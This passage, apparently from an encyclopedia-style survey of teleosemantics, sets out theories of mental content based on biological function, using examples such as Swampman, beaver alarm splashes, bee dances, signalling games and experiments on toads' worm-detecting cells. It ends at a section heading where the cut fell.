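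David Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about the actual world, where the states that have content are products of selection, so a merely possible case like Swampman does not conflict with it. Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of explaining what content is. If Swampman could have beliefs without a history of selection, then a belief's having content cannot simply consist in its having such a history. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that Papineau's position collapses into the view that the concept of a mental state is the concept of something with a certain causal role, which would leave selection little part in the theory. Millikan and Neander's reply is harder to believe, but it preserves the explanation of content that made functions attractive.

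### Functions without history

Bence Nanay's *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2014) explains representation in terms of functions that don't depend on history. It covers only what he calls pragmatic representations, those most directly involved in guiding action. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. R then represents S if R's indicating S would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman can have such representations, since it would help him to register an approaching car. A damaged pineal gland also keeps its function, because secreting melatonin would still be useful. On this account, we can find out what a state represents without reconstructing the distant past.

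Nanay's "would" covers too many possible situations unless something restricts it. The woman in the field would benefit if R indicated poisonous berries, but R does not represent berries. Nanay therefore needs to limit which possible situations count, without using R's content to choose them. His proposal also doesn't settle what the bacterium's state represents, because a bacterium in northern seas would benefit from a state that indicated the sediment and also from one that indicated the direction of the local field.

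Artiga and Garson have criticized Nanay's account of functions. In a 2012 exchange with Neander and Alex Rosenberg, Nanay argued that attributing a function depends on the explanatory context. If this means that a trait's function varies with what someone wants to explain, it creates a problem for a theory of content because, as Garson argues, explaining representation by functions is circular if the functions themselves depend on people's goals and interests.

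Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On his theory, a sensory state R represents S if the mechanism that produces R has the function of making R carry the information that S, and if R can guide behaviour with respect to S. The second requirement helps with the distality problem, because animals usually need to act on dogs and snakes, not on the images in their eyes.

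Piccinini's account still depends partly on history. Whether a trait makes a regular contribution depends on a population, and the relevant population may extend into the past. This reasonably allows for traits that most living members of a species can no longer use, but it complicates the case of Swampman. He is related to no one, so it isn't obvious which population he belongs to. If his structure makes him human, his states can have functions, but if species membership depends on descent, he is the only member of his kind.

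### The argument from conscious experience

Swampman would have all of Davidson's brain activity, so many philosophers think he would be conscious. This makes it harder to deny that he has thoughts. If he has the sort of experience Davidson has when looking at a ripe tomato, it presumably seems to him that something is red. That seeming is a state with content, and it could be wrong.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson's 2002 argument reaches a similar conclusion without Swampman. They direct it against any theory on which content always requires causal connections with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as follows:

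1. Some content is constituted by phenomenology alone, that is, by what it is like to be in a state.
2. Phenomenology is constituted only by narrow factors, meaning factors within the person.
3. Therefore, some content is constituted only by narrow factors.

In support of the first premise, Horgan and Tienson observe that there is something it is like to see a red apple, and something different it is like to believe that there are more than ten Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two). They then imagine two people whose experience is exactly the same. Their experiences need not be equally accurate, since one person might be looking at a real apple while the other is hallucinating. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the two still share states that are about something, and that what they share must come from the experience itself.

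They support the second premise by arguing that events in the world only trigger experiences. Light from the apple starts a causal chain that ends in an experience, but the earlier links aren't part of the experience. If the experience depends only on what is inside the person, so does any content it constitutes, and neither outside causes nor a history of selection can be necessary for that content.

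Dretske rejects the second premise. He holds that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that what it represents depends on factors outside the person, including the history that gave the state its function. Two people with identical brains could therefore differ in what their experiences are like. The view also implies that Swampman, who has no such history, has no experiences at all. If he burned his hand, he would feel nothing, even though he would flinch and cry out.

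Papineau rejects the first premise by denying that consciousness and content necessarily go together, as Neander had also done. On this view, Swampman could have the same sensation as Davidson when looking at a ripe tomato, but the sensation would not represent anything as red. This is easier to believe of an itch or a vague feeling of unease than of vision, where the experience seems to present an object with a colour and a place. Both replies have implausible results, but Papineau's at least does not require Swampman to be unconscious.

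Theorists who offer only sufficient conditions for content can accept that some states get their content from conscious experience. But Horgan and Tienson's examples of such states include seeing an apple, and perception is where causes and functions seemed most likely to explain content.

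## Content fixed by how a state is used

An alarmed beaver slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. A wolf on the bank or a floating log may set off the slap, but diving helps the other beavers only if there is a wolf. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published theories of content in 1984, build on this difference. Dretske asked what R has the function of indicating and found several answers, because R indicated several things at once. Millikan and Papineau look instead at the behaviour R causes. On their theories, R represents the condition that must hold for that behaviour to do what selection favoured it for.

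### Producers and consumers

In Millikan's theory, every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that acts on it. The beaver that slaps its tail produces the splash, and the beavers that dive are its consumers. When the representation is inside a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a mechanism that controls movement. Millikan applies the same scheme to sentences, maps and graphs.

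Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, treats interpretation as a matter of acting. A beaver interprets a splash as a sign of danger just by diving, without any further thought about danger. This avoids the circularity that would arise if a consumer had to understand the message already, as the word "consumer" may suggest.

The producer and the consumer must also be adapted to each other, through natural selection or learning. Slapping the water helps only if other beavers respond, and responding helps only if splashes accompany danger often enough. People act on smoke, but no process has selected fires for producing it, so on Millikan's theory smoke does not represent fire, however well it tracks fire.

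### Normal conditions

We can work out what a splash represents by starting with the consumer's function. Beavers dive at splashes today because diving got their ancestors away from predators. The past dives that helped in this way did so because a predator was near the place of the splash at about the time it happened. Millikan calls this a Normal explanation, and she calls the conditions it has to mention Normal conditions. She capitalizes the word because Normal conditions need not be usual. For example, the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function, though most sperm never get near one.

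Because past successes fix the content, success on a particular occasion doesn't make a representation true. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, believing it has water. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. The belief is still false. Its function was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and the monkey found a drink without the belief performing that function.

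### Mapping rules

A splash represents danger at the place and time it occurs, so splashes at different ponds or on different days have different contents. Millikan therefore assigns content to a whole set of possible signals at once, using a mapping rule that pairs each signal with a condition so that changes in the signal correspond to changes in the condition.

| Signal | What can vary | What it represents |
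|---|---|---|
| Beaver's splash | Place and time | Danger at that place and time |
| Honeybee's waggle dance | Place, time, and the direction and length of the waggle run | Nectar at that time, in a corresponding direction and at a corresponding distance from that place |

A honeybee that has found nectar dances for other bees, and the direction and duration of its waggle run guide their flight. Suppose, for illustration, that each second of waggling corresponds to 500 metres. A run of 3.1 seconds then represents nectar 1,550 metres away, even if no bee has ever made a run of exactly that duration in that direction.

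Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, uses an analogy to explain how a new dance can have a function that depends on the past. One identical twin plays the violin and the other plays the clarinet. The violinist has calluses on the left fingertips, and the clarinettist has one on the right thumb. These calluses protect different parts of the body, so in a sense their functions differ. But every callus also has the function of protecting the tissue just under it, and selection favoured calluses for doing that. Similarly, every dance has the function of sending bees to the place that its own direction and length pick out under the rule.

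Bees can also find nectar by following a false dance. A strong wind might blow them off course to another patch of flowers, or the owner of a bee trap might catch them and carry them to a site with nectar. Millikan says that such accidents don't affect what dances represent, even if some of the bees' ancestors found nectar that way. A dance's content comes from the single explanation that covers most past successes.

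This approach excludes many unwanted causes of R from its content. Logs may cause splashes, but diving away from a log has never saved a beaver. Beavers have also never benefited from escaping the light that a wolf reflects, so the theory favours the distal wolf over the proximal light as the content. Millikan doesn't need Dretske's channel conditions, because her theory can hold even if there were never circumstances in which only danger caused splashes.

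### A signal that is usually false

A beaver can afford a false alarm much more easily than it can afford to miss a predator. Suppose that predators are present 10% of the time, and that a splash follows 95% of predators and 30% of safe moments. Out of 1,000 moments, the numbers are:

| | Splash | No splash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 270 | 630 | 900 |
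| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 365 splashes, or about 26%, are true. Suppose also that getting caught reduces a beaver's fitness by 100 units and diving reduces it by 1, and that when a predator is present, a beaver gets caught if it stays and escapes if it dives. A beaver that ignores a splash then loses 0.26 × 100, or about 26 units, on average, so diving is better. Diving would be better even if only 2% of splashes were true. When there is no splash, the chance of a predator is 5 in 635, or about 0.8%, so a beaver that stays loses about 0.8 units on average, slightly less than if it dived. Selection would therefore favour beavers that dive at a splash and otherwise stay.

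On Millikan's theory, the splash means "danger", even though most splashes are false alarms, because the whole benefit of diving came from the 95 splashes that were correct. The 270 false alarms only wasted the beavers' energy. If the content were instead whatever had the highest backward reliability, the splash would mean "safe", because 74% of splashes occur at safe moments. Forward reliability correctly gives "danger" here, since predators produce splashes more reliably than safe moments do. But if one kind of floating log set off a splash every time, the content with the highest forward reliability would be the log.

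Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He supposes that clouds and aeroplanes cause most eagle calls. The call still means "eagle", because a monkey wastes only a little effort by looking up at a cloud but may die if it ignores an eagle. In a review of one of Millikan's later books, Shea adds that the correlations animals rely on usually hold only for a time and in a limited area. A sign can be worth acting on locally even if it is unrelated to predators elsewhere.

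### Information and functional content

Philosophers and biologists study signals like the splash with a game that David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses an action. Each player's payoff depends on the action and the state. Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the game can also model animals.

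Skyrms proposed in 2010 that a signal's content consists of the changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states. The splash raises the probability of a predator from 0.10 to 0.26 and lowers the probability of safety from 0.90 to 0.74. He measures each change by the same quantity that Usher's theory calls mutual information, which is 1.38 for the predator and −0.28 for safety. In his terms, a signal has "propositional content" only if it rules out at least one state. The splash rules out neither, so it has none. Like information in Dretske's sense, propositional content of this kind can never be false.

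Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, tries to explain how a signal can be false while still basing its content on information. He proposes that a signal's propositional content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which senders use different signals for different states. If the beavers splash only for predators at the nearest such equilibrium, the splash means "danger" and can be false.

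Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, accept that signals have informational content but argue that they also have functional content. A signal has functional content only if a selection process is keeping the behaviour of senders and receivers stable, and only if receivers respond to this signal differently from some other one. Its functional content is then the state that helps to keep the behaviour stable when receivers respond to the signal in that state. For the splash, this is danger:

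| | Danger | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Informational content | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Functional content | 1 | 0 |

Functional content can be divided between states of the world. For example, an alarm call that mostly protects monkeys from snakes but also gives some protection from wild dogs has some connection with both.

The distinction is most useful for explaining deception. In one of the games that Shea and colleagues analyse, high-quality males always give a costly display, low-quality males sometimes give it, and females accept half the males that do. A male that displays is equally likely to be of high or low quality, so the display rules out neither and has no propositional content in Skyrms's sense. But only matings with high-quality males leave both sides better off than they would be without signalling. The functional content of the display is therefore "high-quality male", and a low-quality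 male that displays and mates has deceived the female.

Shea and colleagues also give a formula for functional content, but it works less well for alarms. A state counts only if acting on the signal in that state has a higher payoff than a baseline, which is the average payoff from the best action the receiver could take if it ignored all signals. With the beavers' figures, the best policy without signals is to dive all the time, which has a payoff of −1. Diving at a splash when a predator is present also has a payoff of −1, so danger doesn't count, and the formula gives the splash no functional content. Making predators rarer doesn't help. Once they are present less than 1% of the time, the best policy without signals is never to dive, which has an average payoff above −1, while the payoff from diving is still −1.

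The formal definition gives the wrong result for the splash because its baseline is an average over all states. Beavers keep diving at splashes because, when a predator is there, they lose 1 by diving and 100 by staying, and the average hides this comparison. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has problems and suggest a more local baseline for some games in which signalling reduces payoffs. Their definition in words still gives the right result for the splash.

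### Papineau's route through desires

Unlike a splash, most human beliefs do not lead to one kind of behaviour. Someone who believes that there is cake in the fridge may open it if she is hungry and keep away from it if she is on a diet, so no single action shows what the belief is for. Papineau therefore began with desires. In his early theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured it, so a desire for food is satisfied when the person gets food. The content of a belief is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with. When a belief and a desire for food together lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief is true if there is food in the fridge.

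If desires got their content from beliefs, and beliefs got theirs from desires, the theory would be circular. Papineau avoids this by appealing to selection to explain the content of desires, but many desires have no suitable history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia, which none of his ancestors benefited from doing. Other desires, such as the desire for sunny weather, cannot help to bring about what would satisfy them. Papineau could answer that such desires are built from concepts, which get their content from simpler beliefs and desires. This is not circular as long as selection alone gives some desires their content, but he would have to work out the construction in detail.

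Another worry about circularity concerns explanation. People often explain someone's success by saying that her beliefs were true. But if a belief is true when its condition for success is met, they seem to be saying only that she succeeded because the condition for success was met. A defender can reply that the condition is an ordinary fact about the world, such as food being in the fridge, and that earlier successes made it the content of her belief. That fact helps to explain today's success, which is separate from the earlier ones. This reply removes the circularity, but one can still ask what is gained by also calling the fact the belief's content.

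The word "guarantees" also causes difficulties. Whether a trip to the fridge succeeds depends on other beliefs, such as where the fridge is. Papineau proposed assigning success conditions to whole sets of beliefs and then comparing overlapping sets to find what each belief contributes. But someone whose beliefs are all true will still fail if something goes wrong that she has no beliefs about.

Papineau had doubted that animals without beliefs and desires have states with determinate content, but in 2016 he proposed a more general theory that covers them. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E. R represents the condition C that ensures B leads to E. In this theory, desires are one kind of consumer, with ends such as getting water. Other consumers produce further representations. For instance, a mechanism that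 detects edges may send its outputs to a second mechanism that builds representations of whole objects. Those outputs represent edges because the second mechanism processes them in a way that suits edges.

The theory still needs a rule for which of a behavior's ends determines what a state represents. A beaver that dives avoids a predator, which lets it survive and perhaps reproduce, so the splash might represent danger, a chance to survive, or a chance to have offspring. Papineau chooses between these using Neander's idea of a specific function, which is roughly the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have within its system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so it has performed that function even if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Likewise, a beaver's diving response has performed its function once the beaver is out of the predator's reach, even if the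 beaver starves a week later. Philosophers still disagree about whether specific functions always single out one effect.

Some false beliefs seem to be useful because they are false. Papineau considers the finding that most mentally healthy people overestimate their social standing, and supposes that this has the function of making them more enterprising. A theory that links truth with success might then seem to imply that the belief "I have high status" is true when people with low status hold it. Papineau replies that the belief has a second function, which is to guide action towards whatever the person wants. If someone enters a popularity contest for the prize money because she thinks she is popular, she will get the money only if she is right. Papineau holds that this second function determines the belief's content.

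### What else success depends on

The beavers' dives would not have saved them without oxygen and gravity. These look like Normal conditions too, so the splash might seem to mean "danger, with oxygen present". Several philosophers reply on Millikan's behalf that a representation's content includes only conditions specific to that representation. Beavers need oxygen whether or not there is a splash, so oxygen is not part of what the splash represents.

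Millikan's own reply appeals to the mapping between dances and the world. A bee dance represents the position of the nectar because bees can vary the dance with that position. Following the dance leads to nectar only if the weather is mild, the sun is not eclipsed and there are no traps on the way. But bees cannot vary their dances with any of these conditions, and the bees that follow a dance cannot use such variation, so the dance does not represent them.

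Other conditions are harder to exclude because they are specific to the occasions on which R was useful. A frog gains nothing from catching an infected fly, or from catching a healthy one beside a crow that then eats the frog. Neander argued in 1995 that the frog's state would therefore mean something like "food, uninfected, no crow nearby" on Millikan's theory. In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington finds the same problem in the vervets' leopard call. Running up a tree saves a monkey only from a leopard that is hunting, and a leopard that has just eaten hunts only if it has cubs to feed, so the call would mean "leopard that is hungry or has cubs". But biologists who study the monkeys say only that the call means a leopard, and the monkeys cannot tell which leopards are hungry.

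Millikan replies that the producer has to be sensitive to whatever R represents. No sign of infection reaches the frog's eye, so its visual system cannot have the function of producing R only for uninfected food. She rejects the common reading of her theory on which the consumer alone determines content, and says that her 1989 essay *Biosemantics* left out the producer's role, which her 1984 book had included. On the fuller account, the producer must have had a systematic way of making representations that fit the mapping rule, at least in some conditions, and these representations must have contributed to the consumer's past successes. In 2017 she made the stronger claim that representations produced in the Normal way always carry natural information about what they represent, though not information in Dretske's strict sense.

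The producer's role also helps with an objection from Christopher Peacocke. A belief about all the stars includes stars too far away ever to affect the believer. Her success seems to depend only on the part of the content that could affect her, so it is unclear why the belief should be about the rest. Millikan answers that no mechanism could vary beliefs according to which of their consequences will later affect the believer. She adds that most beliefs about "all" of something concern small groups, such as the belief that all the cookies are gone. Every member of such a group can matter to the believer's success, and these cases could have established the mapping rule that people now apply to stars.

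Withrington objects that Millikan's requirement of sensitivity is too weak to exclude hunger, because it requires only correlation. A hungry leopard is more likely to be near when the monkeys give leopard calls, so the calls are correlated with hungry leopards. Millikan could also require that the monkeys call more often for hungry leopards than for well-fed ones. They don't, so this stronger requirement would exclude hunger. But if the monkeys call just as readily at a good replica of a leopard, it would also exclude "leopard" in favour of "leopard or replica". Millikan therefore needs a requirement that excludes hunger without excluding leopards.

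Withrington proposes a causal requirement. A signal's content must be a condition that makes the response beneficial and that also caused the signal on the occasions that mattered for selection. If several conditions qualify, the content is the one most important to the benefit. For an alarm call, the predator's being a leopard explains the shape and movements that set off the call, but its being hungry does not. This requirement gives the contents that biologists assign, but it relies on a distinction between the properties that cause a call and those that merely accompany its causes. Millikan has a reason to resist any such requirement. Nourishment is invisible, so animals could never represent food as nourishing if the represented property had to cause the representation.

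### The kimu

Paul Pietroski's 1992 story about imaginary creatures called kimu illustrates the same disagreement. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, R, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in R, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because the kimu that have it are out of reach on the hill and survive.

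R helped the kimu only when it led them away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, R therefore means something like "no snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this not credible. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one in front of it. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards the flag.

Millikan accepts that R represents the absence of snorf, and argues that what a state represents can differ from the properties that cause it. The flag is weaker evidence against her than it looks, because her theory also predicts that the kimu will walk towards it. On her account, R is then false, and the kimu makes a fatal mistake. The kimu's indifference to the snorf themselves is stronger evidence. We might expect an animal that represented a place as free of snorf to change course on seeing them there,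 but the kimu has no mechanism for using the sight of a snorf this way.

Carolyn Price, who holds a theory similar to Millikan's, defends this verdict by arguing that contents should make sense of behaviour. Avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills for the view, so a liking for red may be reason enough. It is also unclear whether scientists ascribe contents to simple perceptual states to show that an animal's behaviour is reasonable.

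Papineau suspects that the story seems convincing because readers imagine more than it contains. If the kimu had a general visual system that could also help them find apples or avoid blood, only the presence of red would explain all these successes, and R could mean "red". If R does nothing except send the kimu uphill away from snorf, Papineau sees nothing wrong with taking it to represent safety. This reasonably explains why intuitions differ, and it implies that the content of a perceptual state depends on how many uses the animal has for it.

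Withrington describes a real case with the same structure. Spix's disc-winged bats roost inside rolled-up leaves, and a bat in a leaf calls to guide the rest of its group there. Roosts protect the bats from predators, so a theory based on benefits may imply that the call means "safe from predators here". Biologists say it conveys the roost's location. Papineau could give the same answer by appealing to specific functions, since the mechanism that guides a bat to the call has performed its function once the bat reaches the leaf, whether or not the leaf keeps predators out. But by the same reasoning, the mechanism that guides a kimu uphill seems to have performed its function once the kimu reaches something red. R would then mean "red", as Pietroski thinks, and Papineau would have to explain why the kimu's mechanism has the more distant function of avoiding snorf.

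## Content fixed by what a state is selected to respond to

A common toad will turn towards a small black stripe that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and try to catch it. If the same stripe moves crosswise, the toad mostly ignores it. Neuroscientists know a good deal about the brain cells behind this difference, so philosophers can ask the same question about a real animal that they asked about the imaginary kimu. The toad's response evolved because it led to food, but the cells respond to a shape and a movement, and on Karen Neander's theory that is what they represent.

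### Worms and antiworms

In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) compared toads' behaviour with the activity of single brain cells. They started with a black square with sides of 2.5 millimetres and lengthened it by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 10, either along the direction of movement (a "worm") or across it (an "antiworm"). In the behavioural tests, each stripe moved around the toad at a distance of 70 millimetres, and the researchers counted how often the toad turned towards it. The 20 toads preferred worms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned towards it.

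The researchers then showed stripes to paralysed toads and measured how fast cells in different parts of the visual system fired. The table gives the correlation between the firing rate of each class of cells and the toads' behaviour.

| Class of cells | Cells recorded | Correlation for worms | Correlation for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
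| R4 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 (thalamus) | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) (optic tectum) | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) (optic tectum) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the T5(2) cells, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum, match the behaviour closely for both kinds of stripe. Every class of cell has a correlation of 0.9 for worms, so only the antiworm results distinguish the T5(2) cells from the others. But each correlation is based on average responses at only five lengths, and the R2 cells' correlation for antiworms is not much lower.

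Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes stronger evidence from freely moving toads. When a worm appeared, a T5(2) cell's firing rate rose sharply just before the toad turned. An antiworm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells makes a toad orient and snap as if prey were there.

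The T5(2) cells are excited by T5(1) cells, which are sensitive to worms, and inhibited by TH3 cells in the thalamus, which are sensitive to antiworms. To test what this inhibition does, Ewert's group destroyed the relevant part of the thalamus while recording from a T5(2) cell. The cell then fired in strong bursts at antiworms as well as worms, and the toad tried to catch both. Toads with this damage treat any moving object as prey and no longer flee from large ones.

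Ewert and his colleagues were careful not to call the T5(2) cells worm detectors. The cells respond best to wormlike stripes but also respond to other stimuli, and their activity roughly reflects how likely a stimulus is to fit the toad's category of prey. This leaves open what the firing of these cells, R, represents.

### Response functions

In a review, Martinez describes Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) as the first book-length defence of producer teleosemantics, which explains a state's content by how the state is produced. For Neander, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A system has the function of responding to something in a certain way if it evolved because earlier systems of its type did so. A state R represents a condition C if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to C.

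An object has many properties, and Neander needs to say which of them a system responds to. She uses a test based on what would have happened if the object had been different. An object causes R because it is C, and not because it is Q, if:

1. the object causes R;
2. it would still have caused R if it had been C but not Q; and
3. it would not have caused R if it had been Q but not C.

A toad's T5(2) cells fire in response to things that are small, elongated and moving lengthwise, whether or not they are food. The cells fire at a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm, but not at food that lacks the right shape and movement. Neander therefore takes their firing to represent the shape and movement rather than the property of being food.

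The response evolved because many wormlike things were nourishing, so toads that turned towards them ate better than toads that didn't. But no ancestral toad could see the difference between a nourishing worm and a worthless object of the same shape. A toad that could might have done even better, but selection can only favour a sensitivity that some animals have. The toad's visual system therefore cannot have the function of responding to nourishment.

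The same argument rules out the overly specific contents that cause trouble for Millikan's theory, such as "uninfected food". It also implies that the kimu's brain state represents red, because red caused the state and the absence of snorfs did not. Pietroski thought the state should have this content.

On this theory, a healthy toad that snaps at cardboard has not misperceived it, since the cardboard really is small, elongated and moving lengthwise. The toad gets no food because of its environment. But a toad with a damaged thalamus does misperceive when its T5(2) cells fire in response to an antiworm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that frogs with such damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Errors can also occur without damage. If a grey patch looks red to someone because of the colours around it, their state for red misrepresents the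 patch.

Neander offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual states. Millikan objects that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. That is true, but such thoughts aren't sensory or perceptual states, so the objection doesn't count against the theory. Neander would still need a further account of how concepts get their content, whether from perception or elsewhere.

### Is causation necessary?

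Neander's theory implies that a perceptual state can represent only the kinds of property that cause such states. E. J. Green argues that this gives the wrong content to perceptions of movement. Suppose someone watches a ball roll from one place to another and seems to see a single thing moving. Films produce the same impression with a series of still images, so her visual system would probably have responded the same way if one ball had vanished and another had appeared beside it. By Neander's test, then, the movement of a single thing does not cause her state, so the state represents only that something is in the first place and then something is in the second.

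This objection also applies to the toad, because Neander includes movement in what its state represents. Ewert and colleagues mention that toads distinguish worms from antiworms whether the stripe moves continuously or in steps, so the T5(2) cells may need only a succession of positions. It would not be very surprising if toads represented no more than that, but it is harder to believe that people don't, since then someone who sees movement in a film would be under no illusion.

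People and animals judge how far away things are partly from visual cues that correlate with distance statistically but that distance does not cause. If only the distance had been different, the cue would have been the same, and so would R. Todd Ganson objects that Neander's theory therefore seems to imply that R doesn't represent distance. In *An Alternative to the Causal Theory of Perception*, Ganson (2020) accepts that perception cannot depend on accidental correlations, but argues that two things can be lawfully correlated because they have a common cause. For example, a barometer's fall is a good sign of a storm because low pressure causes both.

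One could meet Ganson's objection by replacing causation with correlation. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, proposes that R represents C if R has the function of covarying with C. This allows R to represent distance, but it also gives the toad's state two contents, "wormlike" and "prey". Collier accepts both, arguing that "wormlike" explains how the visual circuit works and "prey" explains why snapping is appropriate. But replacing causation with correlation also removes Neander's reason for excluding "uninfected food", which was that no frog's eye had ever responded to the absence of infection. A state can covary with something without responding to it, and Collier's defence of two contents does not solve this problem.

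Properties that no ancestor encountered raise a different problem. A new dye may have a shade that never occurred in nature, yet people see it as a definite colour. Neander's theory also requires similarities among representations to match similarities among the things they represent. If one brain state has the function of responding to a reddish orange and another to a yellowish orange, a state halfway between them could represent the shade halfway between those two. This is plausible for a gap in a familiar range, but its implications are less clear for a shade outside that range, where the known cases don't determine how the pattern should continue.

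Neander could also use the idea, shared with Fabian Hundertmark, that selection favours dispositions. Kitchen scales that have only ever weighed apples are also disposed to weigh a melon. Similarly, a visual system that evolved because it was disposed to respond differently to different mixtures of light could have the function of responding to a new mixture. But dispositions cover too much as well as too little. Even if the woman's ancestors had never met a fox, their visual systems would have been disposed to respond to one at dusk as if it were a dog. Neander would need a reason to include the new shade in the function and leave the fox out.

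### Responding to one thing by responding to another

A toad's visual system responds to a worm by responding to the light that the worm reflects. Neander accepts that if selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of responding to the light as well as to the worm, and her basic idea doesn't settle which of them R represents. To solve this problem she adds a second clause. R represents C, and not a cause nearer to R, if:

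1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

Toads respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to wormlike objects, not the other way round. The clause works even though R depends more strongly on the light than on the object, so it no longer matters that nearer causes have a stronger statistical connection to R.

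Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether this clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea that content depends on what a system responds to. One reason for doubt is that the clause chooses between responses by considering what they were for. Responding to wormlike objects was a means of getting food, so the same reasoning might seem to lead to the content "food". Neander can reply that getting food is not the same as responding to food, and that the clause only compares things the system responds to. Peter Schulte agrees that her view is consistent, but thinks it still gives the wrong contents.

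Schulte imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they evolve to snap at the insect only when it is red. Garson explains why this is a problem for Neander, who holds that perceptual states represent surface properties such as colour and shape. An ordinary worm's food value doesn't cause its shape, but the insect's potassium causes its colour, so the toad's visual system responds to potassium by responding to red. Selection favoured the response to red because it was a way of responding to potassium. Neander's clause therefore implies that the toad's state represents the insect as rich in potassium.

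Neander could accept this result for the imaginary toad. But Schulte argues that similar problems probably arise in actual cases of smell. For instance, if decay inside a fruit causes its odour, an animal may respond to the odour as a means of responding to the decay. The clause was supposed to extend content from sensory stimulation to the object, but it seems unable to keep content from extending further, to what lies beneath the object's surface.

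### Constancy mechanisms

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps response functions but replaces Neander's second clause with one based on constancy mechanisms, which keep R matched to a property of an object while the sensory input from that property changes. A sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although it reflects far more light in the sun. A tennis ball doesn't seem to grow as it flies towards someone, although its image on her retina grows.

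In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar quotes Schulte's example of a toad that sees an elongated object 1 centimetre high. The retinal image is 2 degrees high when the object is far away and 32 degrees high when it is very close, and the T5(2) cells fire in both cases. The distances follow from simple geometry, and the last row adds a larger object for comparison.

| Height of object | Distance | Height of retinal image | Does the toad's state for a 1 cm object occur? |
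|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 29 cm | 2° | Yes |
| 1 cm | 1.7 cm | 32° | Yes |
| 4 cm | 7 cm | 32° | No |

The first two rows show that R can occur with very different images, and the last two show that the same size of image can occur with or without R. The object has the same height in both occurrences of R. Schulte concludes that the toad's visual system has the function of producing R in response to objects of that kind, not to any particular retinal image.

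Recordings from toads support the claim that such a mechanism exists. Ewert reports that in freely moving toads, cells in the tectum responded to an object's real size, while cells in the retina responded to the angle it took up in the visual field. The toad can estimate distance from the focusing of its lenses and from how objects shift in its view as it moves. In paralysed toads, even the tectal cells responded only to the angle. The 1978 experiments used paralysed toads, so they could not have shown T5(2) cells responding to real size.

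The appeal to constancy does not exclude a disjunction of images. R might represent "a 2-degree image with signs of long distance, or a 32-degree image with signs of short distance, or ...". Schulte therefore adds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. A normal cause is one of the type that operated when selection favoured the system. If several normal causes tie as the most natural, Schulte holds that the state represents the most immediate of them. In the case of the insects, red and potassium are equally natural, but red is the more immediate cause of R, so R represents red.

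The order of these two conditions matters. If immediacy were applied first, R would represent the disjunction of images, because images are closer to R than insects are. The solution therefore depends on naturalness ruling out every candidate at the senses before immediacy is used to choose among things in the world.

Schulte's theory also requires the constancy mechanism to have been at work during evolution. Balthazar imagines a species whose visual system could adjust to changes in lighting, but whose ancestors always lived in the same light. In that light, each colour always produced the same input at the eye, so this input was present whenever the colour caused R. The input was therefore as much a normal cause of R as the colour was, even though the animals would have seen the colour correctly in a different light. Balthazar considers this a minor objection, since Schulte could either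 restrict his theory to species whose input did vary or accept the odd result.

### Garson's alternative

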